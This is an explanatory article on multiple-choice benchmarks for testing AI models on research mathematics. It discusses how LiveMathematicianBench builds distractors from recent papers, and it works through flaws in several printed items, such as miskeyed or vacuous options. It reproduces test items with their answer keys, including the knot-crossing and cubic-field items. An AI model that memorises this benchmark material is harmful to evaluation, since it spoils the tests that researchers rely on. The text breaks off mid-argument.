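# Multiple-choice tests of research-level mathematics for AI models: wrong options, single correct answers and guessing

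## What is a multiple-choice question in research mathematics, and why use one?

A multiple-choice question in research mathematics asks a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to identify a theorem from a recent paper among several altered versions of it. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. For years the mathematical benchmarks consisted mostly of school exercises and competition problems. The leading models now solve most of those, so some test makers have turned to research papers. The typical result in a paper is a statement with a proof, and a proof is harder to mark than a letter from A to E.

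### The parts of a question

Suppose f is a continuous function on the closed interval from 0 to 1, so its graph is an unbroken curve that includes both endpoints. Which of these statements must be true?

- A. f reaches a largest value somewhere in the interval.
- B. f reaches its largest value at exactly one point.
- C. f has a well-defined slope at every point between 0 and 1.
- D. f equals zero somewhere in the interval.

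Statement A is a standard theorem of first-year analysis, and each of the other statements has a counterexample. A flat line reaches its largest value everywhere, so B is false. A V-shaped graph has no slope at its tip, so C is false. The constant function f = 1 never equals zero, so D is false.

The *stem* is the text before the options. The *key* is the option that the test maker marked as correct, which is normally but not necessarily the true answer. The *distractors* are the other options, which are meant to be wrong but plausible. An *item* consists of the stem, the options and the marked answer.

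The same form works for a new theorem. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMathematicianBench*, built items from papers that mathematicians had posted online between November 2025 and February 2026. One item comes from a paper by Makoto Ozawa about drawing knots on surfaces. Take a knot K and a closed surface F in three-dimensional space (strictly, in the 3-sphere). Three numbers matter:

- c is the smallest number of crossings in any drawing of K on F.
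- t is the tunnel number of K, the number of extra tunnels it takes to turn the space around the knot into a plain solid with handles.
- δ is the "Heegaard deficiency" of F, which depends only on the surface and is zero for an ordinary sphere.

The stem defines these terms and ends by asking for the "strongest quantitative estimate" that holds for c. Each option claims to hold for every knot:

- A. c ≥ 2(t − δ) + 1
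- B. c ≥ 2(t − δ + 1) + 1
- C. c ≥ 2(t − δ)
- D. c ≥ 2t − δ + 1
- E. c ≥ 2(t − δ) + 2

The correct answer is A, the inequality in Ozawa's paper. The question needs the word "strongest" because C follows from A, since a number that is at least 2(t − δ) + 1 is also at least 2(t − δ). Without that word, both options would be correct. According to the project page of LiveMathematicianBench, each item is designed to have one correct option, one that is true but weaker, and three false ones.

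### Four ways of marking

A multiple-choice answer is easy to mark because it is a single letter. In LiveMathematicianBench, a short script finds the last letter the model has boxed and compares it with the key. The harder work is writing wrong options good enough to tempt an expert. The score also doesn't show how the model reached its choice.

The second kind of output is a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes MathArena, a platform that runs a test of this kind, ArXivMath, on recent papers. One edition takes about $100 in model calls and a day of human review. Another model compares each answer with the reference, and on past editions its verdict was right for 99.65% of responses. This format does not test proofs, and it excludes theorems whose content cannot be reduced to a single value.

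Written proofs come closest to what mathematicians produce. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished research, each with a known proof of roughly five pages or less. They argue that a human expert has to grade the answers because one question may have several valid proofs or counterexamples. Such questions are also in short supply. They estimate that a typical mathematician might create and address only a few a year, and they decline to call their ten questions a benchmark. Models can grade proofs much faster than people, but Dekoninck and colleagues point to biases in model judges, including a preference for their own output.

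The last format is the formal proof. The model writes it in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step, so nobody has to trust a judge. But someone must first translate the theorem into Lean, and recent systems built for the task can cost more than $50 per problem. MathArena's version, ArXivLean, keeps only concise statements whose proofs can reasonably be formalized, which excludes much current research.

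The choice among these affects how capable a model appears. In MathArena's September 2026 editions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 91.5% of the final-answer questions right and 35.8% of the Lean ones. The two sets contain different problems, and writing Lean is a separate skill, so the gap does not measure how much mathematics a model can skip when it only has to give a final answer. It does show that a model's score in research mathematics means little unless the reader knows what the model had to submit.

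### The case for options

The main argument for answer options is that they let a test cover more of mathematics. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Proof2Hybrid*, divide mathematical problems into "number-centric" ones, which end in a definite value, and "proof-centric" ones, which often do not. They place most cutting-edge mathematics in the second group. A test that requires a final answer will then miss most of the mathematics it was meant to sample.

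Requiring a short final answer excludes many theorems. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) built *RealMath*, a test with such answers, from research papers. In one run, they extracted 14,747 theorems from 3,922 papers, and a model accepted 407 of them, fewer than 3%, as having a single exact answer. After they turned these into questions and removed the trivial ones, 280 remained.

One theorem that passed the selection gives the number of triangles in a certain family of graphs as q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. Another, which did not pass, is that a constant Γ, defined for a certain class of spaces, is always less than 1/2. If asked for a bound, a model might reply Γ < 1, which is true but weaker than the theorem. It might also reply Γ < 0.4, and the marker would then need new mathematics to find out whether the model is wrong or has improved on the paper.

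LiveMathematicianBench credits RealMath with reducing contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data) but objects that it chose its theorems for ease of marking. That choice excludes ordinary research tasks such as establishing asymptotic bounds in analysis, deriving classification results in algebraic geometry or determining in what sense a random sequence converges. The paper argues for controlling contamination "without collapsing research mathematics into a narrowly verifiable subset of problems".

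Options get around the problem with Γ by fixing the rival bounds in advance. The model chooses between, say, 1/2, 1 and 0.4 instead of proposing its own bound, and the marker compares letters. Other kinds of theorem can be turned into questions in the same way. For an equivalence, "A holds exactly when B holds", the stem can state A and the options can be candidates for B. For an existence theorem, the options can differ in which objects exist and how many there are. He and colleagues sort theorems into thirteen such logical types. The most common in their test are implications and statements about all objects of some class, followed by existence results and bounds.

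This argument seems right for bounds, but it is weaker than it looks for some other types of statement. RealMath did keep equivalences when one side was a value. One of its questions is for which complex numbers α a certain symmetry extends to a larger space, and the answer is α = ±i. Options also don't help with theorems whose whole interest lies in the proof. Zhang and colleagues give P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method of solution, as their example of a statement they would leave out. Anyone can write the statement down, and all the work is in proving it. Adding four distractors would not change that. Options widen the range of statements that a machine can mark, but they don't let it mark proofs.

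Multiple-choice questions can also be graded more fairly. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, point out that programs that compare free-form answers can misread a correct one and that human judgment is subjective, whereas a choice among fixed options gets the same mark every time. If a model's weights are public, the evaluator can compute which option has the highest probability under the model, without having it write an answer. They also value distractors because they can test fine distinctions. One of their questions is about the singular values of a matrix A, and the three options are the eigenvalues of AᵀA, the absolute values of those eigenvalues, and the square roots of those eigenvalues. The square roots are correct, but students often choose one of the other two.

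Misreading has become somewhat less of a worry since then, because MathArena's model judge now compares short answers reliably. Bounds are still difficult to mark, because marking them requires knowing which of two true statements is good enough.

### Which tests use options

Four mathematics tests from 2025 and 2026 use options for all or part of their questions, in rather different ways.

| Test | Size | Options | Material |
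| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveMathematicianBench (2026) | 177 items | five, one correct | theorems from new research papers |
| CompMath-MCQ (2026) | 1,500 items | three, one correct | graduate course topics, written by professors |
| AlgGeoTest (2025) | 456 items | six statements, two correct | definitions and proofs from a reference work on algebraic geometry |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 24% of 2,500 questions | five or more | expert-written questions in over a hundred subjects |

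Only the first takes its questions from new research papers. CompMath-MCQ covers material from master's courses, and the best models tested in its paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, already scored about 91%.

Peng and colleagues' benchmark, AlgGeoTest, departs furthest from the usual form. Each question's six statements come from different places in the source, so a model cannot compare near-identical versions and guess which one was altered. It has to judge each statement separately, knowing only that exactly two are correct. Peng and colleagues also considered true-or-false questions but rejected them, partly because random guessing gets half of them right and partly because models differ in how strict they are about small slips in a proof.

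*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a general test in which most questions call for an exact short answer. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, according to the version that the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors published in Nature in 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The 2025 paper prints one multiple-choice question, from computer science, that could as well be mathematics. It describes a random process that moves around the edges of a graph, one endpoint at a time, and the solver must say for which class of graphs the process always settles into visiting all edges equally often. The five options combine conditions such as "connected", "regular" and "non-bipartite", and the solver has to work out which of them the process needs.

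### Recognizing, finding and proving

Picking a true statement out of five, finding one and proving one are three different tasks. He and colleagues write that a central difficulty of research is determining what might be true. For the knot theorem, somebody first had to suspect that crossings, tunnels and the shape of the surface were related. In the test item, every option already relates them. Each is a lower bound on c made from t and δ, and the options differ only in their constants and in where the factor 2 applies. The proof uses a chain of comparisons with two further measures of the knot, but a model can choose the correct option, A, without giving any of it.

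Eight of the ten questions in First Proof have the form "does there exist" or "is it true that", and Abouzaid and colleagues count the proof as the answer. Without the proof, each of the eight would be an item with two options, and blind guessing would get half of them right on average.

Visible options also let the test-taker work backwards by trying each one on an easy case. Suppose the knot is the simplest one, an unknotted loop, and F is an ordinary sphere. The loop lies on the sphere without crossing itself, so c = 0, and t and δ are also zero. Options B, E and D then become 0 ≥ 3, 0 ≥ 2 and 0 ≥ 1, which are all false, so the test-taker can rule them out using only the definitions.

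The key, A, also fails for the unknotted loop, because it reduces to 0 ≥ 1. The inequality requires a knot that crosses itself at least once on F, but the item omits this condition and its options are worded "for every knot". Only C of the five options passes the check. The item is therefore *miskeyed*, meaning that its key is wrong or is not the only right option. A model that tried the unknotted loop and answered C would be marked wrong.

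## How are plausible wrong options written?

A language model wrote the knot question, its correct answer and its four wrong options. The pipeline built by He and colleagues is a series of scripts and model calls that turns a month of new papers into finished test items. A mathematician wrote the instructions for its models. School tests instead take their wrong options from mistakes that pupils make, and most of what researchers know about good wrong options comes from those tests.

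### From a paper to a stem and a key

The pipeline first downloads mathematics papers from a chosen month. The month has to fall after the training cutoff of the models under test (the date their training data ends), so that the papers can't be in that data. A script then joins each paper's source files into one text and looks for the main theorem. It searches only the introduction, because authors usually state their main result there. If that fails, a language model searches more of the paper. The software then expands the author's abbreviations and collects nearby definitions, so that a reader can follow the theorem on its own.

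Introductions are a problematic source of theorems because they also state other people's results. One printed item comes from a November 2025 paper about coloring the edges of graphs, but its theorem is labeled "Nešetřil & Rödl, 1976". The item therefore tests a result nearly fifty years old, which may well have been in the models' training data. The proof outline printed beside it is for the paper's own, newer theorem.

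Next, a language model writes a short outline of the proof and sorts the theorem into one of thirteen logical forms, each with its own instruction for writing the stem. For an implication, the stem contains all the assumptions and asks for the strongest conclusion. A script rejects stems with giveaway phrases, and a repair step adds missing definitions.

He and colleagues write that the key should isolate one decisive feature of the theorem, such as a sharp bound. But the two stem instructions they print call for the theorem's full conclusion, and many of the printed keys include it. In one key, a set of numbers is finite or eventually repeats, and an algorithm can find the repeating pattern, tell whether the set is finite, and list its elements if so. A distractor writer can change any of these four claims.

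### Four ways to alter a theorem

The model that writes the distractors receives the theorem, the proof sketch, the stem and the key. He and colleagues distinguish four kinds of alteration:

- A *controlled perturbation* changes a detail of the conclusion, such as a constant, an exponent or the direction of an inequality. One printed theorem says that the largest surface in a certain family has area at least 2π², and a distractor says at most 2π².
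- A *semantic weakening* is true but claims less. A theorem about moving charged particles says that certain equations have exactly one solution of a given smoothness. A distractor says that they have at least one.
- A *semantic strengthening* claims more than the theorem does. For the same equations, another option promises a smoother solution.
- A *property confusion* replaces a property with a related one. A sequence of functions can approach its limit at every point but at very different speeds (pointwise convergence), or everywhere at a common speed (uniform convergence), and a distractor can exchange the two.

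How a wrong option alters a theorem depends on the theorem's logical form. If a theorem states that an object exists, a wrong option may strengthen it by adding that there is only one. If it states that two kinds of object correspond one to one, a wrong option may let several objects of one kind correspond to the same object of the other.

He and colleagues print their distractor instruction for equivalences, which is stricter than this list. It allows only one option that is true but weaker than the key, always in position C. The evaluation script later shuffles the options, so a model can't identify this one by its position. Each distractor may differ from the key in only one or two mathematically meaningful places, and the three false ones must also match the key in structure and rough length. For 85 of the 177 items, the pipeline then replaces the key with a statement that one of the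 other options is correct but a stronger result exists.

### A worked example

The item below uses Mantel's theorem (1907), which is simple enough to show how this works. Current models know the theorem well, so the item would be useless as a test.

A graph here is a network of points with edges joining some of the pairs, and a triangle is three points that are all joined to one another. By Mantel's theorem, a graph with n points and no triangle has at most n²/4 edges. The limit for ten points is 25 edges, which you can reach by splitting the points into two groups of five and joining every point to all five in the other group.

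The stem could be "Let G be a graph with n points and no triangle. Which is the strongest statement that holds for every such G?"

- A. G has at most n²/4 edges.
- B. G has at most n²/5 edges.
- C. G has at most n²/3 edges.
- D. G has at most n²/4 edges, and its points split into two groups with no edge inside either group.
- E. Every point of G has at most n/2 neighbors.

The correct answer is A. Option B changes the constant, and a solver who mistakes a good graph for the best one would choose it. For example, ten points can be arranged in five pairs around a ring, with each point joined to all four points in the two neighboring pairs. This graph has no triangle and 20 edges, exactly n²/5, but the graph with two groups of five has 25.

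Option C is the weaker claim, and it is true because n²/3 is larger than n²/4. It is also the right bound for a different theorem, about graphs without four mutually joined points. A solver who remembers the wrong theorem will choose C, and so will one who checks that C is true and stops there.

Option D is the stronger claim. The triangle-free graph with the most edges does split into two groups with no edges inside either group, and a solver may assume that every triangle-free graph does. A ring of five points is a counterexample.

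Option E confuses an average with a maximum. Mantel's theorem is equivalent to saying that in a triangle-free graph with n points, the points have at most n/2 neighbors on average. A star with ten points, where one central point has edges to the nine others, has no triangle, but its center has nine neighbors, which is more than n/2 = 5.

D and E each imply A, so either would be a better answer than A if it were true. The solver therefore has to find out that they are false and cannot dismiss them as too weak.

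### What the proof sketch adds

A writer who had only the theorem could produce B and C by changing the number under n², and could carry on to n²/6 and n²/7. The proof suggests less mechanical errors. It has four steps:

1. Two joined points have no neighbor in common, because a common neighbor would complete a triangle. Their numbers of neighbors therefore add up to at most n.
2. Add up this inequality over all the edges, and call the number of edges m. A point with d neighbors appears d times and contributes d each time, so the sum of all the d² is at most mn.
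3. The numbers d add up to 2m, because every edge has two ends. For a fixed total, the sum of the squares is smallest when all the numbers are equal, so it is at least (2m)²/n.
4. Hence 4m²/n ≤ mn, and so m ≤ n²/4.

Step 1 limits the total number of neighbors of two joined points to n. A reader who mistakes this for a limit of n/2 on each point arrives at E. In a star with ten points, the center has nine neighbors and each outer point has one. Their sum is 10, the most step 1 allows, but the center has more than n/2 = 5 neighbors.

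He and colleagues ask for this kind of link between proof and distractor. The model has to pick out one to three "load-bearing" steps from the sketch, and each false option has to violate a condition that comes from them. The model also records what it tampered with. One of the printed theorems concerns cubic fields, number systems that arise from cubic equations. Its sketch notes that different fields can have the same discriminant, a number that one computes from the field. The theorem guarantees a minimum number of fields, and a distractor guarantees the same minimum number of discriminants. A solver who treats the two counts as interchangeable will accept it. (Whether the option is provably false is another matter.)

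For the other two false options in that item, the model raised a minimum from k/2 to (k + 1)/2 and removed a small correction from an exponent. It could have written both from the theorem alone, so the sketch seems to have influenced only one of the three false options.

The sketch that the pipeline draws from the paper sometimes has no step to break when writing a distractor. For one theorem about groups, it contains little more than a note that the groups come from earlier work and that the proof has "several new ideas".

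Some indirect evidence suggests that the sketches matter. Showing models the sketch along with the question raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.8% to 53.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 43.5% to 57.1%. One would expect this if the distractors depend on steps in the proof, but an outline of the proof should help on almost any question about a theorem. A better experiment would compare distractors written with and without the sketch.

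### Revision and the quality score

After the first draft, a model rereads the distractors and rewrites any that a solver could reject without doing mathematics. The Mantel item would probably need rewriting, because D is much longer than A, and E is the only option that does not mention the number of edges. A writer could change E to "G has at most n²/4 edges, and no point has more than n/2 neighbors", but then three of the five options would contain n²/4, which is also a clue.

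Each item then gets a quality score from 0 to 8, with up to two points for each of these questions:

- Do the stem and the distractors avoid giving away the answer?
- Does it take mathematical knowledge to see that the key is true?
- Do the distractors separate understanding from guessing?
- Are the distractors plausible, precise and varied?

The pipeline discards items that score below 5. (An appendix gives the condition as "> 5", but the names of the data files contain "ge5", which suggests that a score of 5 was enough.)

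An item can pass on its total score despite scoring zero on one of the four questions. For example, an item that gives away its answer still passes if it scores 2, 2 and 1 on the other three. None of the questions covers whether the distractors are false.

The score is also a prediction, because the distractors have not yet been tried on a test-taker. Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery say in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks* that there is no agreed way to make such predictions, and that the measures in use sometimes fail to match how distractors perform in real exams. In LiveMathematicianBench, a model is tested on the distractors later, during the filtering for difficulty.

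### Wrong answers that people really give

Schools have a better source of wrong options in their pupils' wrong answers. Shin, Guo and Gierl (2019), in *Multiple-Choice Item Distractor Development Using Topic Modeling Approaches*, describe two ways to collect them. Teachers can predict common errors from experience, or they can set the question without options and sort through what pupils write. The second is preferable because it uses real answers, but it takes a lot of reading, since a test of 100 five-option questions needs 400 wrong options. To speed this up, Shin and colleagues used a program that groups texts by the words in them. With it, they identified 22 plausible misconceptions in 1,515 answers that tenth-graders had written to one biology question.

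In mathematics, a teacher can often tell from a single wrong number which mistake a pupil made and what to explain. *LOOKALIKE* (Parikh, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2025) used 1,434 questions for pupils aged 10 to 13, in which teachers had described the mistake behind each wrong option. One question asks for 130% of 40, which is 52. A pupil who adds the two numbers gets 170, and one who takes 13% gets 5.2.

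*A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* cites earlier work on students who scored below chance on tests with wrong options of this kind. These students strongly favored particular wrong options rather than spreading their answers evenly.

Feng, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models*, tested whether language models can predict the mistakes pupils make. They compared several methods on about 1,400 school questions, with an average of 4,000 pupil responses per question. The best method, which gave ChatGPT three similar questions as examples, reproduced at least one of the three human-written wrong options for 74% of the test questions and all three for 11%. They also trained a model to solve the questions and used its wrong answers as options,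 but this reproduced at least one human-written wrong option for only 10% of questions.

These models are old, and current ones probably do better, but the task seems hard even with much more information. In *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models each student's earlier answers, 49 on average, and had them predict which wrong option the student would choose on a new question. With the best of five models, their method was right 32.1% of the time on one of their datasets.

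A theorem from last month has no record of wrong answers to draw on, because nobody has set it as an exam question and too few specialists could attempt it to produce thousands of answers. The closest substitute would be the false versions that its authors believed for a while, but papers rarely print those. LiveMathematicianBench instead uses the proof, which shows which conditions matter, and a model imagines how someone might neglect them. Teachers predict errors in a similar way, but they have experience with the students they are testing.

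Wrong options written by a single model may also cover a narrow range of errors. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compares wrong options from several language models and shows that those from models in the same family, Qwen, are more alike.

Benchmark makers could instead use models' own wrong answers as options. Models are the test-takers here, so these would be real errors from the right population, and a model can answer the same stem many times. Feng and colleagues got poor results from sampling a model's wrong answers, but they were trying to match children's errors. LiveMathematicianBench already has a model answer each stem without options, in order to remove easy items, so wrong answers are available. Using them would bring back the marking problem, because someone would have to establish that each answer is wrong, and for a new theorem that may take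 a specialist. A wrong option made by altering a theorem at least comes with a reason why it should be false.

### How many wrong options do any work?

Many distractors attract almost nobody. *Distractor Functioning in Modified Items for Test Accessibility* (Rodriguez, Kettler and Elliott, 2014) gives the example of a question about who won the 1932 US presidential election, where one option is Daniel Boone, who was never president. Such an option adds reading time without revealing what the test-taker misunderstands.

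Test researchers commonly call a distractor "functioning" if at least 5% of test-takers choose it. Some also require that it attract weaker test-takers more than stronger ones. By either standard, most items have few functioning distractors. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 514 four-option items from nursing exams in Hong Kong. No distractor functioned in 12.3% of the items, and only one did in another 34.8%. *An investigation into the optimal number of distractors in single-best answer exams* reports an average of 1.82 functioning distractors across 480 five-option items. All four functioned in 7.1% of those items.

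A question may not have four common errors to use as wrong options. Feng and colleagues note that some school questions have only one, so teachers fill the remaining places with options that hardly anyone will pick.

In 2005 Michael Rodriguez combined 27 articles from eighty years of research and concluded that three options, one correct answer and two distractors, are best in most settings. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes his reason, that "in most cases, only three are feasible". Going from four options to three raised the share of correct answers by about 4.4 percentage points and had little or no effect on reliability, which is how consistently the test ranks people. In a 2014 study, Rodriguez and colleagues removed the weakest of three distractors from 39 mathematics items and simplified the wording. The items became about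 6 points easier. Across these items and 39 reading items, more than 70% of the distractors got better at separating weak pupils from strong ones.

*Rarely selected distractors in high stakes medical multiple-choice examinations* argues, however, that the 5% rule is too strict for well-prepared candidates. At most about 5% of the candidates in those exams are unprepared and fail, so a distractor that only they choose is working as intended. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% raised the share of items with more than two functioning distractors from about 13% to about 62%.

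The best model on LiveMathematicianBench chose wrong options more than half the time, so several of a question's wrong options could be plausible enough for models to choose. One round of answers is too few to check this. He et al. compare eight model settings, so an option chosen by just one of them already has 12.5% of the answers. Their scripts can ask each question repeatedly and save the letter chosen each time, so enough runs could show which wrong options models never choose.

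MMLU-Pro, a widely used general test for language models, added more options per question, contrary to Rodriguez's advice. Its predecessor, MMLU, has four options per question. MMLU-Pro has up to ten, and about 83% of its 12,032 questions have all ten, according to *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026). A random guess on a ten-option question is right 10% of the time, compared with 25% for a question with four options.

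Some of the arguments for using three options don't apply when models take the test. Extra reading time matters little to them, and a model can also write the additional distractors. But plausible errors are still scarce. A model that can easily rule out seven of the ten options will guess right a third of the time, as it would on a three-option item. Using ten options also doesn't prevent models from relying on an option's position. *ABCD* (2026) finds that many models get their best MMLU-Pro scores with the options in the original order, and that even small changes of position can lower their scores substantially.

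Five options, as in LiveMathematicianBench, look like a reasonable compromise for research theorems. More options would lower the score from random guessing, but each distractor is a new mathematical claim that someone has to check, and a ten-option item contains nine of them.

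## How can several options turn out to be right, or one say nothing?

A distractor made by weakening a theorem is always true. In the Mantel item, for example, the theorem gives the bound n²/4, so the weaker bound n²/3 also holds. Such a distractor is a wrong answer only if the stem asks for more than a true statement.

Most stems in LiveMathematicianBench ask for the "strongest" statement. One statement is stronger than another if it implies the other but not the reverse. This wording doesn't guarantee a single right answer by itself, although He and colleagues write that with it "we ensure there is a unique answer for questions of all logical types". Suppose a stem is about n³ − n for whole numbers n, and the options include "it is even" and "it is a multiple of 3". Both are true and neither implies the other, so no option is the strongest unless the list also includes one that implies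 both, such as "it is a multiple of 6".

A distractor that strengthens the theorem is wrong only if it is false, and papers rarely show that it is. Mathematicians publish what they can prove, which may be less than what is true. If Mantel had proved only n²/3, and a test maker had used n²/4 as the distractor that claims too much, the script would have marked the best answer wrong. If the stem had specified the strongest bound proved so far, n²/3 would have been correct, but only until someone proved n²/4. Under the test's instruction for implications, stems should use the phrase "can be proved", but most of the printed stems use "holds", and neither phrase limits the answer to what the paper proved.

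LiveMathematicianBench prints 13 of its 177 items, one for each logical form, with the theorem behind each. A short argument is enough to check many of the items. The 13 items are illustrations, not a random sample, so the number of faulty ones can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole test. The project page, last updated on March 23, 2026, lists no corrections.

### Two wordings of one statement

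One item is about sets of numbers from 1 to N in which no k numbers have the same least common multiple for every pair. Let f be the largest possible sum of the reciprocals of the numbers in such a set. Tang and Zhang (2025), in *Harmonic LCM patterns and sunflower-free capacity*, proved that f is at least log N raised to the power c − o(1), where c is given by a formula in k and o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows.

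Distractor B has the exponent c + o(1) instead. The o(1) term shrinks to zero and can be positive or negative, so the sign in front of it makes no difference, and B states the theorem. This is one of the items in which the pipeline replaced the key with the sentence "One of the remaining options is correct, but a stronger result can be proven", which was meant for lists that don't include the theorem.

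Distractor C was supposed to be the weaker statement. It has the exponent c − o(1) "for some positive constant" c, but the stem has already defined c by a formula. A solver who uses that definition will read C as a statement of the theorem too.

An item about groups has a similar problem. Its stem defines "McDuff superrigid in the strongest sense" but not "McDuff superrigid". The key uses the shorter term and a distractor uses the longer one, so a solver cannot tell from the item whether the two options differ.

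### The authors' defense of one item

He and colleagues defend one item at length, to show that its distractors are "demonstrably false". It is the item about cubic fields and their discriminants. The theorem concerns runs of k whole numbers, from d + 1 to d + k, and it guarantees many runs with two properties:

- Every cubic field whose discriminant is in the run has a class number above H, where H can be any number chosen in advance. (The class number measures how badly unique factorization fails in the field.)
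- At least k/2 cubic fields have their discriminants in the run.

"Many" means that the number of suitable d up to X is at least a constant times X^(1 − κ − ε), where ε is any positive number and κ is a fixed constant. The stem has no value for κ. The item has separate cases for positive and negative discriminants, but the arguments below work for both.

Distractor D replaces k/2 with (k + 1)/2. It is said to be wrong because the bound comes from an explicit construction and "a bigger lower bound cannot be achieved", but a construction with k/2 fields shows only that k/2 is possible. Also, the number of fields is a whole number, so D is not a bigger bound when k is odd. For k = 3, "at least 1.5" and "at least 2" mean the same.

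For k = 2, D requires two fields with discriminants in a run of two consecutive numbers. This follows from the theorem for k = 3, which gives at least two fields with discriminants among d + 1, d + 2 and d + 3. A cubic discriminant leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so d + 1 and d + 3 cannot both be discriminants. Two of the fields therefore have discriminants in either the pair d + 1, d + 2 or the pair d + 2, d + 3.

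For a larger even k, we can apply the theorem to a much longer run of length one more than a multiple of k. If no k consecutive numbers in it had more than k/2 fields, then every kth number, starting with the first, would have to be a discriminant. But in a long enough run, one of these numbers is a multiple of p³, where p is a prime above 3 that does not divide k, and no cubic discriminant is a multiple of such a cube. So D is true for every k, and because it implies the theorem, it is a better answer than the theorem would have been.

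Distractor E removes ε from the exponent. He and colleagues call it false because ε comes from deep conjectures about counting number fields and cannot be removed. But this is a limit of present methods, and the real number of suitable d may well be larger than anyone can prove. E would also become a theorem if someone proved the result with a smaller κ, because even a tiny improvement in κ outweighs a small enough ε.

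Distractor B, which counts discriminants instead of fields, is false, but the defense given for it does not prove this. The defense is that it is "not realistic" for a smaller set to have the same lower bound, yet two sets of different sizes can both have at least k/2 members. B fails when k = 16. A discriminant leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and only eight of any 16 consecutive numbers do. One of those eight is a multiple of 16, which a cubic discriminant never is, so at most seven are discriminants, and B requires eight.

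The design can work, as the item about coloring graphs shows. Its correct answer is that for every k there is a graph G that does not contain k mutually joined points, but in which every coloring of the edges in red and blue produces k − 1 mutually joined points with edges of a single color. In distractor B, G still has no k mutually joined points, but every coloring must produce either k such points in red or k − 1 in blue. If every edge is colored red and k is at least 3, neither occurs, because there are no blue edges and G has no k mutually joined points. The same coloring disproves another distractor, and a similar argument disproves the third.

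### Options that say nothing

An option or part of an option is *vacuous* if it is true but gives no information about the mathematics in question. Distractor C of the cubic-field item keeps the condition on class numbers but drops the guarantee of k/2 fields. A run without any cubic discriminants then qualifies, because a condition on every field in the run is met when there are no fields.

Such runs are common. One occurs whenever d + 1 is a multiple of 5³, d + 2 a multiple of 7³, and so on through k different primes. A fixed share of all whole numbers d satisfies this, which is more than C requires, so C is true, but one can prove it without knowing anything about class numbers. The mathematicians who proved the theorem had thought of this. He and colleagues quote them in the proof sketch as saying that the guarantee "also ensures that our first assertion is not vacuous".

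Another item has an empty phrase in its answer key. Every whole number is a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ...) in which no two are neighbors in the sequence. To get the number's Fibonacci digits, go from the largest Fibonacci number used down to 1, writing 1 for each one used and 0 for each one skipped. For example, 16 = 13 + 3 becomes 100100. *Geometric Progressions meet Zeckendorf Representations* (Marques and Trojovsky, 2025) considers sequences such as the powers of 2 and forbids certain patterns in the last few digits. Let S be the set of exponents n for which the digits of 2ⁿ avoid these patterns.

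According to the key, S is "either finite or ultimately periodic". A set is ultimately periodic if, from some exponent n₀ on, membership in it repeats with a period p. Every finite set is ultimately periodic with period 1, because nothing after its last element belongs to it, so the words "finite or" are redundant.

According to the rest of the key, an algorithm can compute n₀ and p, decide whether S is finite, and list its elements if it is. Distractor C was meant to be weaker than the key, but the two are equivalent. C includes only the claims that S is ultimately periodic and that an algorithm can compute n₀ and p, but the rest of the key follows from these. To decide whether S is finite, one can test the p consecutive exponents starting at n₀. If any of them is in S, then S is infinite. Otherwise S is finite, and testing the exponents below n₀ gives the full list.

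A third kind of empty clause is about the proof. One theorem is that a structure called the exceptional lattice is trivial for every hyperbolic lattice of rank at least 46. Distractor E makes the same claim about lattices and adds only that a certain step "already forces" it, without the paper's case-by-case analysis. In ordinary logic, any statement implies a true conclusion, so the added clause holds automatically. It is false only as a description of the published proof, and a shorter proof could make it true.

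### Stronger statements that may be true

Distractor E of the reciprocal-sum item replaces k with k + 1 in the formula for the exponent. For k = 3, this raises the exponent from about 0.368 to about 0.520. Elsewhere in their paper, Tang and Zhang already have a better bound for k = 3, with an exponent of about 0.439. The distractor's exponent lies between that and their upper bound of about 0.890.

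Luo, Yang and Zhu proved in *The exponent of harmonic LCM avoidance* (September 2026) that an exact exponent exists for every k, and gave a formula for it as the limit of values computed from finite families of sets. But nobody has worked out its value even for k = 3, where the best known bounds remain 0.439 and 0.890, so whether E is false is still open. The formula implies that a single large enough finite family would prove E for k = 3, and Luo and colleagues describe how to search for such families by computer.

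Distractor D of the same item is false. For k = 3, its exponent is 1, which is above the upper bound of 0.890. For every larger k, its exponent is greater than 1, which is impossible because the reciprocals of the integers from 1 to N add up to only about log N.

In another item, a distractor that claims more than the correct answer is also true, because of older theorems. The item involves two n-dimensional spaces, M and N. M is closed (finite in extent and without an edge) and aspherical, meaning that it unrolls into a space without holes of any dimension, as a torus unrolls into flat space. Cutting a ball out of each space and gluing what remains together along the cuts gives the space M # N. The theorem says that, under certain conditions, every complete metric on M # N without negative scalar curvature is Ricci-flat, meaning that a certain average of the curvature is zero in every direction.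 Distractor B replaces "Ricci-flat" with "flat", meaning no curvature at all.

In two and three dimensions, Ricci-flat and flat are the same. In higher dimensions they can differ, but not on M # N, as one can show with results that Jeff Cheeger and Detlef Gromoll published in 1971:

1. Suppose N stretches to infinity. Unrolling M then produces a space with infinitely many copies of N attached, so it goes off to infinity in infinitely many separate places. A complete Ricci-flat space has at most two such places, so N must be closed.
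2. A closed Ricci-flat space unrolls into a flat space of some dimension k, combined with a closed piece. Its loops, apart from finitely many variations, combine like those of a k-dimensional torus.
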